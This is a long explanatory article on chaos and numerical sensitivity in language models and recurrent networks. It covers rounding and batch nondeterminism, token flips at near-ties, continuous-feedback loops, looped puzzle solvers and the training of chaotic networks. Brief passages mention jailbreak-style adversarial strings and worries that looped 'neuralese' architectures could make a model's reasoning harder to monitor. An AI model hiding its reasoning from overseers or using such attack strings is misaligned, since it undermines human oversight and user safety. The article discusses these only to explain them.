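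The feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately, also amplified differences. Differences in a block's most sensitive direction grew in every layer, and differences in a randomly chosen direction grew on average in all but the first few layers.

Normalization counteracts this. It rescales the state to a standard size before each block, which removes the part of a difference that only makes the state larger or smaller. If an earlier block doubled the state's size, normalization also halves the difference the next block receives. Residual connections add each block's input to its output, so a difference can bypass the normalization and reach later layers.

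With all the parts working together, a difference grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed about the same through the middle layers and shrank in the last layers. Jaca and colleagues suggest that it shrinks because the model is settling on its next token. They found the same pattern in a second model, Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters.

Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, had earlier proposed a "quasi-Lyapunov exponent" for this kind of growth. If a difference has size δₘ at layer m and δₙ at layer n, the exponent is

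λ = (1/(n − m)) × ln(δₙ/δₘ)

Li and colleagues call their exponent "quasi" because a true Lyapunov exponent is defined for one rule repeated over unlimited time, while a language model has a fixed number of layers that all differ. They changed single numbers inside a 40-layer model as it read the sentence "Cats are animals". Most of the effects shrank in the early layers, and many grew in the deep layers. Jaca and colleagues found nearly the opposite. The methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but the disagreement suggests that researchers do not yet have a standard way to measure how such effects grow or shrink. Li and colleagues also report that the model's internal numbers grow exponentially with depth, so differences in the deep layers may look large partly because all the numbers there are large.

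Either way, any growth in differences from layer to layer happens while the model produces one token. Chaos in writing would require differences to grow from token to token. Li and colleagues defined a second exponent for growth between tokens but did not measure it.

In their other experiment, Li and colleagues set the smallest 5 per cent of the numbers in each layer's output to zero, and the model's accuracy on 11,528 multiple-choice questions fell by more than 20 per cent. They take this as a sign of chaos, but the experiment tested a different kind of sensitivity. Sensitivity to initial conditions means that a single small change at the start grows while the rule the model follows stays the same, and interfering at every layer changes that rule.

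### Limiting how far back the model can look

Attention is the only part of the model that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Jaca and colleagues therefore limited it to the most recent w tokens and watched how the first-divergence time changed:

- When w was 1, each token could attend only to itself, and the runs never separated.
- When w was very small, they separated almost at once, because the altered prompt made up most of what the model could see.
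- When w was of intermediate size, they often never separated. The first new tokens came out the same in both runs, and soon the model could see only those tokens and no longer the altered prompt.
- When w was large enough to keep the prompt in view, the runs separated after a delay.

Jaca and colleagues conclude that attention carries the chaotic growth. The experiment shows that attention carries the disturbance forward, but the intermediate case fits poorly with the claim that the growth is chaotic. In the logistic map, the difference created by a single change at the start sustains itself, whereas in this model it died out unless the model could keep attending to the altered prompt.

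### Rounding and batch size

In everyday use, rounding errors have an effect similar to altering a prompt's embeddings, and they depend on the order in which the computer adds numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the resulting 8 to 1,230, it gets 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

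Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traces varying answers mainly to changes in the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. When there are few requests, the software splits each long sum between several processor cores to keep them all busy, but when there are many, one core can do a whole sum. This changes the order of the additions, and therefore the rounding. Users cannot know how many other people are using the server, so from their side the load is noise from outside the model. Varying answers are often blamed on the many parts of a graphics processor finishing in an unpredictable order, but He showed that this is not the main cause. The same multiplication on the same processor gave exactly the same result 1,000 times in a row.

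He asked a model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses shared the same first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When he used software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

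The effects can be large. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models under greedy decoding with 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, and the length of its answers typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. But the competition had only 30 problems, so each was worth 3.3 percentage points.

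Rounding still matters when a model samples its tokens. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that the probabilities themselves vary between runs, mostly for tokens whose probability is between 0.1 and 0.9.

### Near-ties decide when the text changes

Rounding errors occur at every step, yet two runs may match for hundreds of tokens. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) investigated why the text changes at one step and not another. They ran six models in each of two common 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16, which round differently. Across the models, 49 to 100 per cent of the answers differed between the two formats.

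In the smallest model, 59 of 100 answers to maths problems differed. Where these answers first diverged, the typical gap between the scores of the top two tokens was about 0.00001, and in 30 cases the two were exactly tied. In the answers that stayed the same, the typical gap was 5.9. The rounding errors inside the model were about equally large in both groups. So a token flips mainly because the top two tokens are nearly tied, not because the errors have grown unusually large. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent, while another gave "have" 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent.

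Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, examined a single step in more detail. They changed the embeddings of a prompt by amounts close to the limits of the computer's arithmetic. The computer rounded most of these changes away, but a few made the model's internal state jump. They call the range in which rounding errors dominate "chaotic". With larger changes, the model's real response outweighed the rounding. The jumps come from the arithmetic, not from the function the model is meant to compute. When they averaged 100 runs with a little added noise, the measured sensitivity fell from more than 900 to about 600, close to the theoretical value of 615. Their "chaos" also occurs within one pass through the layers, so it involves no growth over time.

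Many flips change the wording but not the result. Du and colleagues found that a model with 3 billion parameters wrote the same program in both formats for only 26 per cent of coding problems, but the programs gave the same test results for 98 per cent. On maths problems, 19 per cent of the model's answers were right in one format and wrong in the other. These changes nearly cancelled out, so its overall accuracy was 27 per cent in one format and 28 per cent in the other. The overall statistics were much easier to predict than the exact outputs, as is often true of chaotic systems too.

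### Is "chaos" the right word?

Jaca and colleagues argue that language models show the main signs of chaos and operate near its edge. Some of this fits the working definition. Under greedy decoding the ideal map is deterministic, and normalization keeps the inputs to each block bounded. One objection is that a model with a limited context window has a finite number of possible contexts and must eventually repeat itself, but this isn't very important in practice. With a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and a window of 3,096, the number of possible contexts has about 16,000 digits, and a computer running the logistic map must also repeat itself eventually.

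The lack of a positive Lyapunov exponent is a more serious problem. The distance between two runs can shrink before a flip, and afterward it reaches its limit too fast for anyone to measure a steady rate of growth.

A small disturbance can take many tokens to cause a flip even if it never grows. Suppose it shifts the gap between the top two tokens by the same amount at every step. Sooner or later the model will reach a gap smaller than the shift, and the runs will separate. If this happens at one token in a hundred, the runs will match for about 100 tokens on average. With a disturbance a tenth as large, it will happen at roughly one token in a thousand, and the runs will match for about 1,000 tokens. In a chaotic system, the same reduction in the disturbance would add only 2.3 Lyapunov times to the prediction horizon, because the horizon grows with the logarithm of the precision.

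The data on rounding fit the waiting explanation better. The 32-bit format FP32 rounds 65,536 times more finely than BF16. If errors grew exponentially, the finer rounding would delay the flips by only about 11 Lyapunov times. Unless the growth was very slow, that delay would usually be over long before the end of a long answer. Yet when Yuan and colleagues gave a reasoning model 500 maths problems, more than 90 per cent of its answers differed between set-ups in BF16 and only 2.2 per cent in FP32. The waiting model is rough, since the shift varies from step to step and some texts contain more near-ties than others. But if it is broadly right, the first-divergence time mostly measures how often a model reaches a near-tie, and is not much like a Lyapunov time.

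Language models seem closer to the inhibitory spiking network of Monteforte and Wolf than to the logistic map. In that network, very small errors died out, but deleting one spike put the network on a different trajectory. A flipped token resembles a deleted spike because it is a large change for the model and every later step depends on it.

Jaca and colleagues offer two further pieces of evidence. They plotted when the model's internal state returned close to an earlier one, and found patterns like those of known chaotic systems. They also estimated that the trajectory had far fewer dimensions than the 1,536 available. However, they compared the trajectory with random vectors, which is a weaker check than the surrogate data that EEG researchers use. Slowly varying noise can also appear to have a low dimension, and in the model's last layers, neighbouring tokens tend to have similar states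 because they belong to the same topic.

Jaca and colleagues' comparisons of whole trajectories also come from one small model, and larger models may behave differently. The evidence of chaos is better when the model doesn't have to choose a token. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) reports positive Lyapunov exponents in a model that takes its own output probabilities directly as input.

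"Sensitive" describes ordinary text generation better than "chaotic" does. Even if errors never grow exponentially, someone who doesn't know the exact rounding may still be unable to predict what a long answer will contain.

### Repeatable answers in 2026

Operators can remove most of this unpredictability by using more precise arithmetic, which makes flips rare, but Yuan and colleagues note that full FP32 doubles the memory and time a model needs. They propose storing the parameters in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits for each calculation, which uses 34 per cent less memory than full FP32 and is almost as repeatable. According to *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026), much of the arithmetic already uses 32 bits, and new errors mostly arise when the software shortens the results to 16 bits between operations.

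Horace He's solution is batch-invariant computation, which adds the numbers for each request in the same order no matter how many other requests the server is handling. This makes the rounding errors the same every time, but not smaller. In his test, answering 1,000 requests took 26 seconds without this method, 55 seconds with a first version of it, and 42 seconds with a better version of the attention step.

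Less than a year later, vLLM and SGLang, two popular open-source programs for running language models, both offered this as an option, according to *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026). The paper also reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek uses batch-invariant computation in training its V4 model. However, the programs' standard settings still don't guarantee repeatable answers. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that changing only the load on SGLang changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 maths problems.

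Operators leave these modes off mainly because they are slow. Xin and colleagues measured delays per token 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as with standard settings. *CoRun* (2026) reports that batch-invariant operations can cut a server's token output by up to 74 per cent. *LLM-42* (January 2026) found that a single request for a repeatable answer could slow a whole batch by 56 per cent, and suggested that this was why people used the feature mostly for debugging and verification. The slowdown is shrinking, though. Xin and colleagues' own system fixes only the few choices that depend on the batch, and takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the standard settings.

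The existing modes also don't always give identical results. A server may process a long prompt in pieces or reuse stored results from an earlier request, and either can change the rounding. Qin and colleagues compared models' scores under such variations. vLLM's batch-invariant mode gave identical results in every test of one Llama model, but for a Gemma model, the special modes of both programs produced some mismatches in every type of test. They then built a system with a computer-checked proof that these variations cannot affect the scores, and its scores matched in all 5,488 comparisons. The proof covers a fixed model and set-up, so someone trying to reproduce an answer on different hardware, for example in a safety audit, could still get a different one.

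### Prompt sensitivity and adversarial examples

Language models are also sensitive to how people word their requests. Islam and colleagues cite a study in which asking a model to play a role turned about 14 per cent of its correct answers into wrong ones. Unlike chaos, this sensitivity doesn't require differences to grow over time, though people sometimes call it chaotic. Even a model that answers with a single token can be sensitive to wording, just as the rule x → 1,000x, applied once, turns a small difference into a large one. Changing a word is also a large change by the standards of chaos theory, and it may alter the meaning of the request.

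Adversarial examples are inputs designed to make a model fail, such as a string of characters that gets a chatbot to answer a harmful request. Image classifiers have them too, even though a classifier processes each picture once and has no trajectory. The attacker searches for the rare change that works, whereas in a chaotic system almost any small change grows. Many attacks also depend on the model being predictable. Islam and colleagues mention "universal" triggers, phrases that cause failures across many inputs, and an attacker could not reuse a phrase if its effect varied unpredictably each time.

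Batch-invariant computation solves neither problem. With identical rounding, a badly worded question gets the same wrong answer every time, and a successful attack becomes easier to repeat. Developers must address these failures by changing what the model has learned or by filtering its inputs and outputs.

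## What happens in models that feed their internal state back to themselves?

Some AI models become chaotic in the strict sense when they feed a continuous state back to themselves. They don't have to pick a token between rounds, so even a tiny difference in the numbers fed back carries over. Brains and recurrent networks also pass on a continuous state, so these models resemble them more than an ordinary chatbot does, although the models don't imitate neurons.

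The effect of chaos depends on whether the model eventually settles. Chaos can change the text a language model produces when the model is fed its own averaged output. In a looped model that solves a puzzle, chaos often changes only how long the model takes and which wrong answers it passes through before the solution.

Looped models became a public concern in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes the worry that the architecture could make the model's reasoning harder to monitor. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) connects Astra with looping but treats its architecture as rumour.

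### Feeding back an average of words

In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (October 2026), Timothy Jones studied language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Normally, the software feeds the model the embedding of the chosen token as its next input. In this experiment, the software instead fed it the average of all token embeddings, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. If a model gives "cat" 60 per cent and "dog" 40 per cent, its next input lies between the embeddings of the two words, slightly closer to "cat". A published method called Soft Thinking uses nearly the same kind of feedback to help models reason.

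The rule for one step is

F(x) = p₁(x)·e₁ + p₂(x)·e₂ + … + p_V(x)·e_V

where x is the vector that the model reads, V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary, e₁ is the embedding of the first token, and p₁(x) is the probability that the model gives that token after reading x. In the smallest model, x is a list of 896 numbers and V is 151,936.

At every step, the model's input is the same short prompt, which tells it that it is talking with another AI, followed by the single vector x. The input leaves out earlier vectors, so the same rule produces each new x from the last, as in the logistic map. The state stays bounded because an average of embeddings cannot lie outside the region they span. The working definition of chaos therefore applies directly.

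Jones varied two settings, temperature and steering. The software divides the scores by the temperature, T, before turning them into probabilities. Steering adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state at a middle layer. The main steering vector came from the difference between the model's average state after eight philosophical sentences and after eight neutral ones, and was at most 12 per cent of the state's typical size. Steering made chaos more common, but eleven of fourteen models were chaotic at some temperatures without it. Random steering vectors of the same size caused at least as much chaos as the philosophical one.

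### What makes differences grow

A small difference between two runs grows or shrinks at each step according to the matrix of slopes of F, which is a product of three factors:

slopes of F = (1/T) × Σ × J

J is the Jacobian of the whole transformer, from its input to its final internal state. Σ is the covariance of the token embeddings under the model's own probabilities. It is large when several tokens with very different embeddings compete, and close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability. (Some models use different embeddings for input and output, and Σ then combines the two.)

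The temperature affects both 1/T and Σ. Suppose only two tokens compete and their scores differ by 1. The table gives the size of Σ/T as a multiple of the squared distance between their embeddings.

| Temperature | Probability of the leading token | Size of Σ/T |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.025 |

Small differences barely affect the average at low temperatures, because one token gets nearly all the probability, or at high temperatures, because changes in the scores barely affect the probabilities. Amplification is strongest in between. In four long series of runs without steering, Jones found chaos only at temperatures between about 0.6 and 1.9. But if two tokens are almost tied, Σ/T can be large even at a low temperature. Rounding errors also change ordinary text at these near-ties.

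Jones proved that the loop must settle to a single fixed point if the temperature is high enough. But the proof applies only at temperatures over a thousand times higher than any at which the unsteered loops were chaotic, so it doesn't help to find where chaos begins.

In the smallest model, the transformer's layers make cycles and chaos possible. Competition between tokens is not enough on its own, because if the transformer passed its input straight through, a quantity like energy would fall at every step and the loop could never cycle or wander forever. The extra growth from steering comes mainly from Σ/T, because steering makes more tokens compete.

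### Repeating text, period doubling and hidden chaos

In one detailed scan of the smallest model, about 30 per cent of the combinations of temperature and steering strength gave chaos. That figure is not typical of the model, because Jones chose the region after seeing earlier scans. Over a much wider range of settings, it was 7 per cent. In most of the non-chaotic combinations in the detailed scan, the loop settled into a repeating text, such as "is it is it". Ordinary reasoning models also repeat themselves at low temperatures, but *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) traces this mainly to errors in what the models have learned.

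Some of the chaos was temporary. Jones first classified each setting after 600 steps, then ran a random sample of 192 chaotic ones for 100,000 steps. In 49 of them the loop eventually settled into a cycle, in some cases after tens of thousands of steps. The other 143 did not settle within the 100,000 steps.

A chaotic loop mostly reuses the words of nearby repeating texts in an irregular order. One loop alternated unpredictably between paragraphs containing "The question" and "The existence". When Jones compared seven chaotic loops with copies that started 10⁻¹⁰ away, the texts first differed after 10 to 151 steps.

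The chaos has few dimensions. At one strongly chaotic setting, the two largest Lyapunov exponents were 0.274 and −1.052 per step, so small differences grew in only one direction, whereas large random networks have many such directions. The Kaplan–Yorke formula gives a dimension of 1 + 0.274/1.052, or 1.26, in a space of 896 dimensions.

A language model with half a billion parameters can become chaotic in the same way as the logistic map, which has one variable. As Jones changed the steering strength, a cycle of three states became a cycle of six, then 12, and so on up to 1,536. Each of the nine doublings needed a smaller change in steering strength than the one before. In the logistic map and many similar systems, the ratio between successive changes approaches Feigenbaum's constant, 4.6692. The last ratio measured in the language model was 4.6688.

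These doublings don't necessarily appear in the text. The cycle of six states produced the same three tokens twice, with slightly different probabilities each time. Chaos can also be invisible in the text. Along one line of settings, Jones found 182 chaotic loops, and in 65 of them the most probable tokens repeated exactly for all 2,000 measured steps, so the text alone would look periodic. In one of these loops, the top token's probability at one point in the repeating text varied irregularly between 0.235 and 0.254.

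### Forecasting how long a loop lingers

Chaos limits forecasts of a trajectory, but the network's derivatives can be used to predict some features of these loops, such as how long a loop stays near a cycle that no longer exists.

A repeating cycle can disappear at a fold, the bifurcation where a stable cycle meets an unstable one and both vanish. Just past the fold, nothing holds the loop in place, but it still slows down where the cycle used to be. There, one combination of the 896 numbers, u, largely determines the motion. With each lap it changes according to

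new u = u + aε + bu²

where ε is the distance past the fold. Jones computed a and b from the network without fitting them to any trajectories. When ε is small, u changes little on each lap and the loop takes many laps to get past. At distances of 0.000003, 0.00001, 0.00003 and 0.0001 in steering strength, the formula predicted passages of 144, 71, 34 and 14 laps, and the network took exactly that long.

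Jones then tested the method at four new folds, recording the forecasts before running the test trajectories. Of 48 passage times, 42 were within one lap of the forecast. The six misses were all at one fold, where passages were 3 to 5 per cent shorter than predicted. The count of 42 is based on a smooth approximation, which was only the secondary forecast in the first round of tests. The choice makes little difference, because the approximation was right for all 24 passages in that round and the primary forecast was right for 23.

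These tests started the loop at chosen points close to the vanished cycle. When the loop ran freely, it kept returning to the same region from different points. The forecasts for individual visits were typically off by 4 to 8 per cent, but the largest error was 71 per cent. The theory predicts how long the almost regular stretches last, not the text between them.

Kim (2026), in *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, had made similar forecasts for very small looped models. Each model had to decide whether an input number was positive or negative, sometimes after the number had disappeared. All fifteen networks in the main experiment were perfectly accurate, but they reached their decisions in different ways. As the evidence against a wrong decision grew stronger, the fixed point for that decision disappeared at a fold in some networks. In others, it became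 unstable and the network's state began to oscillate around it. In the rest, it persisted over the whole range Kim tested.

The random starting weights mattered more than the training task. For the networks with folds, Kim could predict decision times to within a few per cent from each network's derivatives. The formula did not apply to the oscillating networks. Accuracy tests cannot show which dynamics a network has, and networks with the same design and test scores may differ in how predictable their running times are.

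### Proofs that some loops are stable

A simulation may miss slow changes, and rounding may distort its results. Jones avoided both problems for three cycles by using interval arithmetic, in which the computer replaces each number with a range certain to contain the true value. The calculation covered all 24 layers of the smallest model and its whole vocabulary.

One proof shows that a cycle of eight states exists and attracts all states close enough to it. Another shows that two different stable cycles exist at the same settings. One cycle produces "is it" and the other produces a blank line followed by "The existence", so the model's eventual text can depend on where the loop starts.

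The guarantees apply only very close to the cycles. For the cycle that produces "is it", the proof covers states whose numbers all differ from the cycle's by less than about 10⁻²⁰⁵, far below the rounding error of an ordinary computer. The proof doesn't show which cycle a practical starting point will reach. Jones has no comparable proof that the chaotic loops stay chaotic forever.

### Changing only the batch

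To see when rounding differences between batches matter, Jones ran each of 192 chaotic and 192 periodic loops twice in 64-bit arithmetic, changing only the batch layout. During the last 500 of 1,500 steps, the two runs produced different text in 173 chaotic loops and seven periodic ones. The chaotic runs separated at about the time their Lyapunov exponents implied, showing the steady exponential growth that researchers did not find in ordinary text generation.

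Near a stable cycle, the feedback shrinks the rounding errors. But in the much less precise BF16 format, the internal states of the two runs separated within a step or two at almost every setting, including the periodic ones.

Jones also tested whether rounding changed the answers to real problems. With Soft Thinking, a model with 7 billion parameters gave different answers to 21 per cent of 256 maths word problems when the batch size changed from 16 to 8. With ordinary greedy decoding, only 2.3 per cent of its answers changed. But the continuous feedback may not be the main cause, because 17.6 per cent of answers still changed when the same procedure fed back only the most probable token. The model also got at most 30 per cent of the problems right with this procedure, compared with 89 per cent with ordinary greedy decoding.

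Three better reasoning models also gave different answers when the batch changed, but nearly always on problems where they reached a limit on the length of their reasoning or answer. On problems they finished within the limits, changing the batch altered only 3 of 480 Soft Thinking answers. Rounding may therefore matter much less for completed reasoning, although Jones does not consider that rate settled.

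### Two loops that influence each other

Two copies of a chaotic loop can stay together if they exchange enough of their output. Jones gave each copy a mixture of its own next input and the other's, with a share c coming from the other copy. When c is below a half, a small difference between the copies grows on average at the rate

λ + ln(1 − 2c)

where λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent of a single loop. The difference should therefore shrink once c exceeds ½(1 − e^(−λ)). For a loop with λ = 0.098, that is a little under 5 per cent, and two copies that started close together did synchronise at about that value.

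More chaotic loops needed a larger share to synchronise. In one case the copies repeatedly and suddenly diverged even above the predicted threshold, because λ is an average and some parts of a trajectory amplify differences more than others. Synchronised copies can still be chaotic, so an observer may be unable to predict either one in detail even though they match.

### How far the results on chaotic text apply

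These experiments use a much simpler loop than a chatbot does, because a chatbot's context grows as it writes. In one model with 7 billion parameters, feeding back more vectors made chaos more common. The model was chaotic at about a third of the tested temperatures when it received one vector, and at more than four-fifths when it received the last 8 or 16.

Jones used the same prompt for most of the work. In the smallest model, all 19 versions of the prompt produced some chaos, but at different temperatures and steering strengths. Larger models could also be chaotic. In a model with 70 billion parameters, about a fifth of the settings in one steered region produced chaos. Jones studied folds, cycles and proofs mostly in the smallest model, and tested no safety property. The results show that a trained language model can be chaotic, but not how often chaos would occur in a deployed system.

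### Looped models on hard puzzles

Unlike Jones's text loop, a looped model passes its internal state directly to the next round, without averaging over words. Developers usually want that state to settle. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) treats a stable fixed point as the end of the reasoning process. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that looped language models often settle, with each layer reaching its own fixed state.

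A model that eventually settles can still be hard to predict before it does. *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning* (Lai, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studied several looped models on Sudoku, mazes, the arithmetic puzzle Countdown and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. These models usually start from an arbitrary internal state, such as a random vector. The researchers changed only this state, keeping the model and puzzle the same. They took a random two-dimensional slice through the possible starting states, ran the model from each point on a grid in that slice, and counted the loops until its answer stopped changing.

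Easy puzzles gave large, smooth areas on a map coloured by these counts. On hard puzzles, areas with different counts were intricately mixed, and magnifying the map revealed more detail. These are fractal basins, where a basin is a set of starting states with the same outcome, in this case the time to settle rather than the final answer.

Measuring the starting state more precisely helps less when the boundary is fractal. Suppose the starting state is known to within ε, and the share of starting states whose settling time is uncertain is proportional to ε^α. At a smooth boundary α is 1, so halving the error halves the uncertain share. At a fractal boundary where α is 0.2, halving the error reduces the uncertain share by only 13 per cent.

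In some models, the basin boundaries become simpler under greater magnification, so they are not fractal at every scale. Lai and colleagues compare this to a double pendulum with friction, which moves chaotically until it has lost too much energy. A model with such boundaries may be unpredictable at practical levels of precision but fairly predictable from extremely precise measurements.

To measure how mixed the settling times were, Lai and colleagues divided each map into small boxes and calculated

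−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

for each box, where pᵢ is the share of starting states in the box with settling time i. The average over all boxes is the basin entropy. A box where every run takes five loops scores 0, and one where half take five and half take nine scores 0.69. Basin entropy rose strongly with the average number of loops that a puzzle needed.

Some of this increase may come from the measure itself, because puzzles that take longer can have a wider range of settling times. But the researchers found a similar pattern with α, which depends on how the uncertainty changes with scale. They also reproduced the results for mazes and Countdown with different models.

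### Getting stuck near almost correct answers

The delays come from saddles, states that attract a trajectory along some directions and repel it along others. A run can approach a saddle, slow down and then leave. Two runs that arrive close together may leave in different directions and take very different times to reach the solution. This is called transient chaos, movement that looks chaotic but ends when the system settles.

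Lai and colleagues decoded the internal states near saddles and found almost correct answers, which were grids with repeated digits in Sudoku and routes into dead ends in mazes. The further neighbouring runs separated before coming together again, the more often the model changed its answer on the way, so the separation seems to reflect a search through plausible answers.

Something similar happens in Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, read out its preferred answer after every loop on 260 multiple-choice questions. When it was asked what starfish are, its answer changed from "fish" to "echinoderm". The model switched answers in 32 per cent of cases, and in 72 per cent of those the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. The new answer was correct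 only 52 per cent of the time.

Cui and Ye did not compare runs from nearby starting states, so their results don't show that small differences grow. In Jones's tests, Huginn settled or oscillated but was not chaotic.

### How a small model acquired transient chaos

To find out where the saddles come from, Lai and colleagues trained a small looped model to solve sets of eight equations with eight unknowns. Each unknown could be 0, 1 or 2, and the arithmetic wrapped around, so that 2 + 1 gave 0. Each problem had 3⁸, or 6,561, candidate answers.

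Early in training, the model had many stable fixed points, most of them wrong answers. It moved smoothly to a nearby one and stayed there. The researchers measured small differences over the length of a run and found that these shrank in every direction.

After about 150,000 training steps, the wrong answers lost their stability and became saddles, so the model could leave them and began to reach the correct solution. Its accuracy and basin entropy rose abruptly at the same time, so the model was easiest to predict before this change, when it was usually wrong. Small differences also began to grow in some directions, but only in the unknowns that take several steps of elimination to solve, not in those that direct substitution can solve.

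Lai and colleagues call such slowdowns an inevitable consequence of hard problems. They found a strong connection in several small models, but didn't prove that every efficient solver must work this way. Another method might avoid the saddles or spend less time near them.

### When chaos changes the answer

If a puzzle has one solution and every run reaches it, differences between runs disappear by the end. A user may not be able to predict how long the model will take or which wrong answers it will consider, but will get the same answer each time. Jones's chaotic text loop has no such endpoint, so differences between its runs persist and usually lead to different text.

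Part of this contrast comes from how Lai and colleagues selected their data. They excluded any slice in which fewer than 90 per cent of the starting states reached the model's final solution, and any in which more than 1 per cent of the runs reached the loop limit. This makes sense for a study of settling times, but their statistics therefore cannot show how often the starting state changes the answer.

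In another looped Sudoku model, the starting state sometimes does decide the answer. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found puzzles with two competing attractors, one correct and one false. When the model started closer to the correct attractor, it solved the puzzle in one or two steps, but when it started closer to the false one, it stayed at that false attractor for many steps or forever.

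This model always starts from the same state, so Ren and Liu changed the puzzle instead, by swapping the digits for one another. This changes the model's trajectory but not the logic of the Sudoku. Taking a majority vote over several relabelled versions raised the model's accuracy from 55 to 73 per cent. A model can reach a wrong answer without chaos. In their example, a clear line separated the two attractors, so the outcome was hard to predict only for states near that line.

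A time limit can also make a model's answer unpredictable when its solving time is unpredictable. In Kim's networks with folds, the share of problems still unsolved after N loops fell in proportion to 1/N² when the problems were evenly spread in difficulty. A problem still unsolved after 100 loops would then need about 100 more on average. If the operator stops a puzzle solver before it settles, it outputs whatever answer it is near at that moment, which may be a Sudoku grid with a repeated digit.

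## Does training remove chaos, and is training itself chaotic?

Training can remove chaos from a network or create it. Engelken and colleagues trained a chaotic random network to produce a sine wave, and it stopped being chaotic. But the small equation solver of Lai and colleagues developed transient chaos as it learned to find correct answers. Designers can also build stability into a network from the start.

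Training is a dynamical system too, with the weights as its state. Its average results are fairly easy to forecast, but a tiny change early in a training run can produce a model that behaves differently.

### Why chaos makes gradients explode

Developers train most networks by gradient descent. They measure a network's error, called the loss, and calculate its gradient, which describes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. They then adjust each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

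In a recurrent network, a weight affects the state at every step, and each effect passes through all the later steps. The calculation therefore needs to know how a small change in the state z at step r alters the state at a later step t:

∂z_t/∂z_r = J_t × J_(t−1) × … × J_(r+1)

Each J is the Jacobian for one step. The largest Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the long-run growth rate of this product, so over n steps the gradient grows or shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(λn). If λ is 0.1 per step, the gradient grows by a factor of about 22,000 over 100 steps. If λ is −0.1, it shrinks by the same factor, and the network can hardly learn from anything that happened 100 steps earlier. Researchers call these problems exploding and vanishing gradients.

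Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2021), in *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs*, proved that in all the main types of recurrent network, gradients stay bounded if the network settles to a stable fixed point or cycle, but grow without limit from almost every starting state if it has a chaotic attractor. An exploding gradient is correct, because a tiny change in a weight really would greatly change the state of a chaotic network 100 steps later. But the gradient can't predict the effect of a weight change of any practical size.

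Some designs avoid the problem by forcing the network to settle. Mikhaeil and colleagues object that such a network can't learn to imitate a chaotic system, such as the weather. They suggest letting the network be chaotic but replacing its state with real data during training, at intervals that depend on the system's Lyapunov exponents. This gives errors less time to grow.

### Taming a chaotic network

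Sussillo and Abbott (2009), in *Generating Coherent Patterns of Activity from Chaotic Neural Networks*, found a way to train chaotic networks without sending gradients back through time. They used random networks much like the 1988 model, typically with a coupling strength g of 1.5. The output was a weighted sum of the neurons' activities and was fed back into the network.

FORCE learning changes the output weights so quickly that the output is nearly right from the beginning. The network then receives feedback close to the target, such as a triangle wave, and this suppresses the chaos as a strong external input would. At first the weights have to keep changing to hold the output on target. The changes gradually shrink, and when they stop, the network can produce the wave by itself. Learning the triangle wave took only four cycles.

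The small errors in the feedback helped make the trained network stable. An earlier method fed back the exact target during training, and the network often drifted away from the target afterwards because it had not been trained to correct its own errors. When Sussillo and Abbott mixed the exact target with the network's own output, most networks were stable only if the target made up less than 15 per cent of the feedback.

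Starting from chaos also helped, with training taking fewer cycles and leaving smaller errors as g increased. Learning failed when g was below 0.75, and also above 1.56, where the feedback was too weak to suppress the chaos. *Supervised learning in spiking neural networks with FORCE training* extends the method to spiking neurons, and *Comparison of FORCE trained spiking and rate neural networks* finds a similar upper limit for spiking and rate networks.

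In 2013, Rodrigo Laje and Dean Buonomano trained the connections inside a chaotic network instead of its output weights. They gave a network of 800 neurons a brief input and recorded the trajectory of its activity over the next two seconds or so. Then they trained the network to repeat this trajectory despite noise and different starting states. The choice of trajectory hardly mattered, because other neurons could learn to turn any sufficiently complex pattern into a useful output.

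After training, the network returned to the trajectory when disturbed. In one demonstration, its output controlled a pen that wrote the word "chaos". A 10-millisecond disturbance distorted the writing, which recovered within a few hundred milliseconds.

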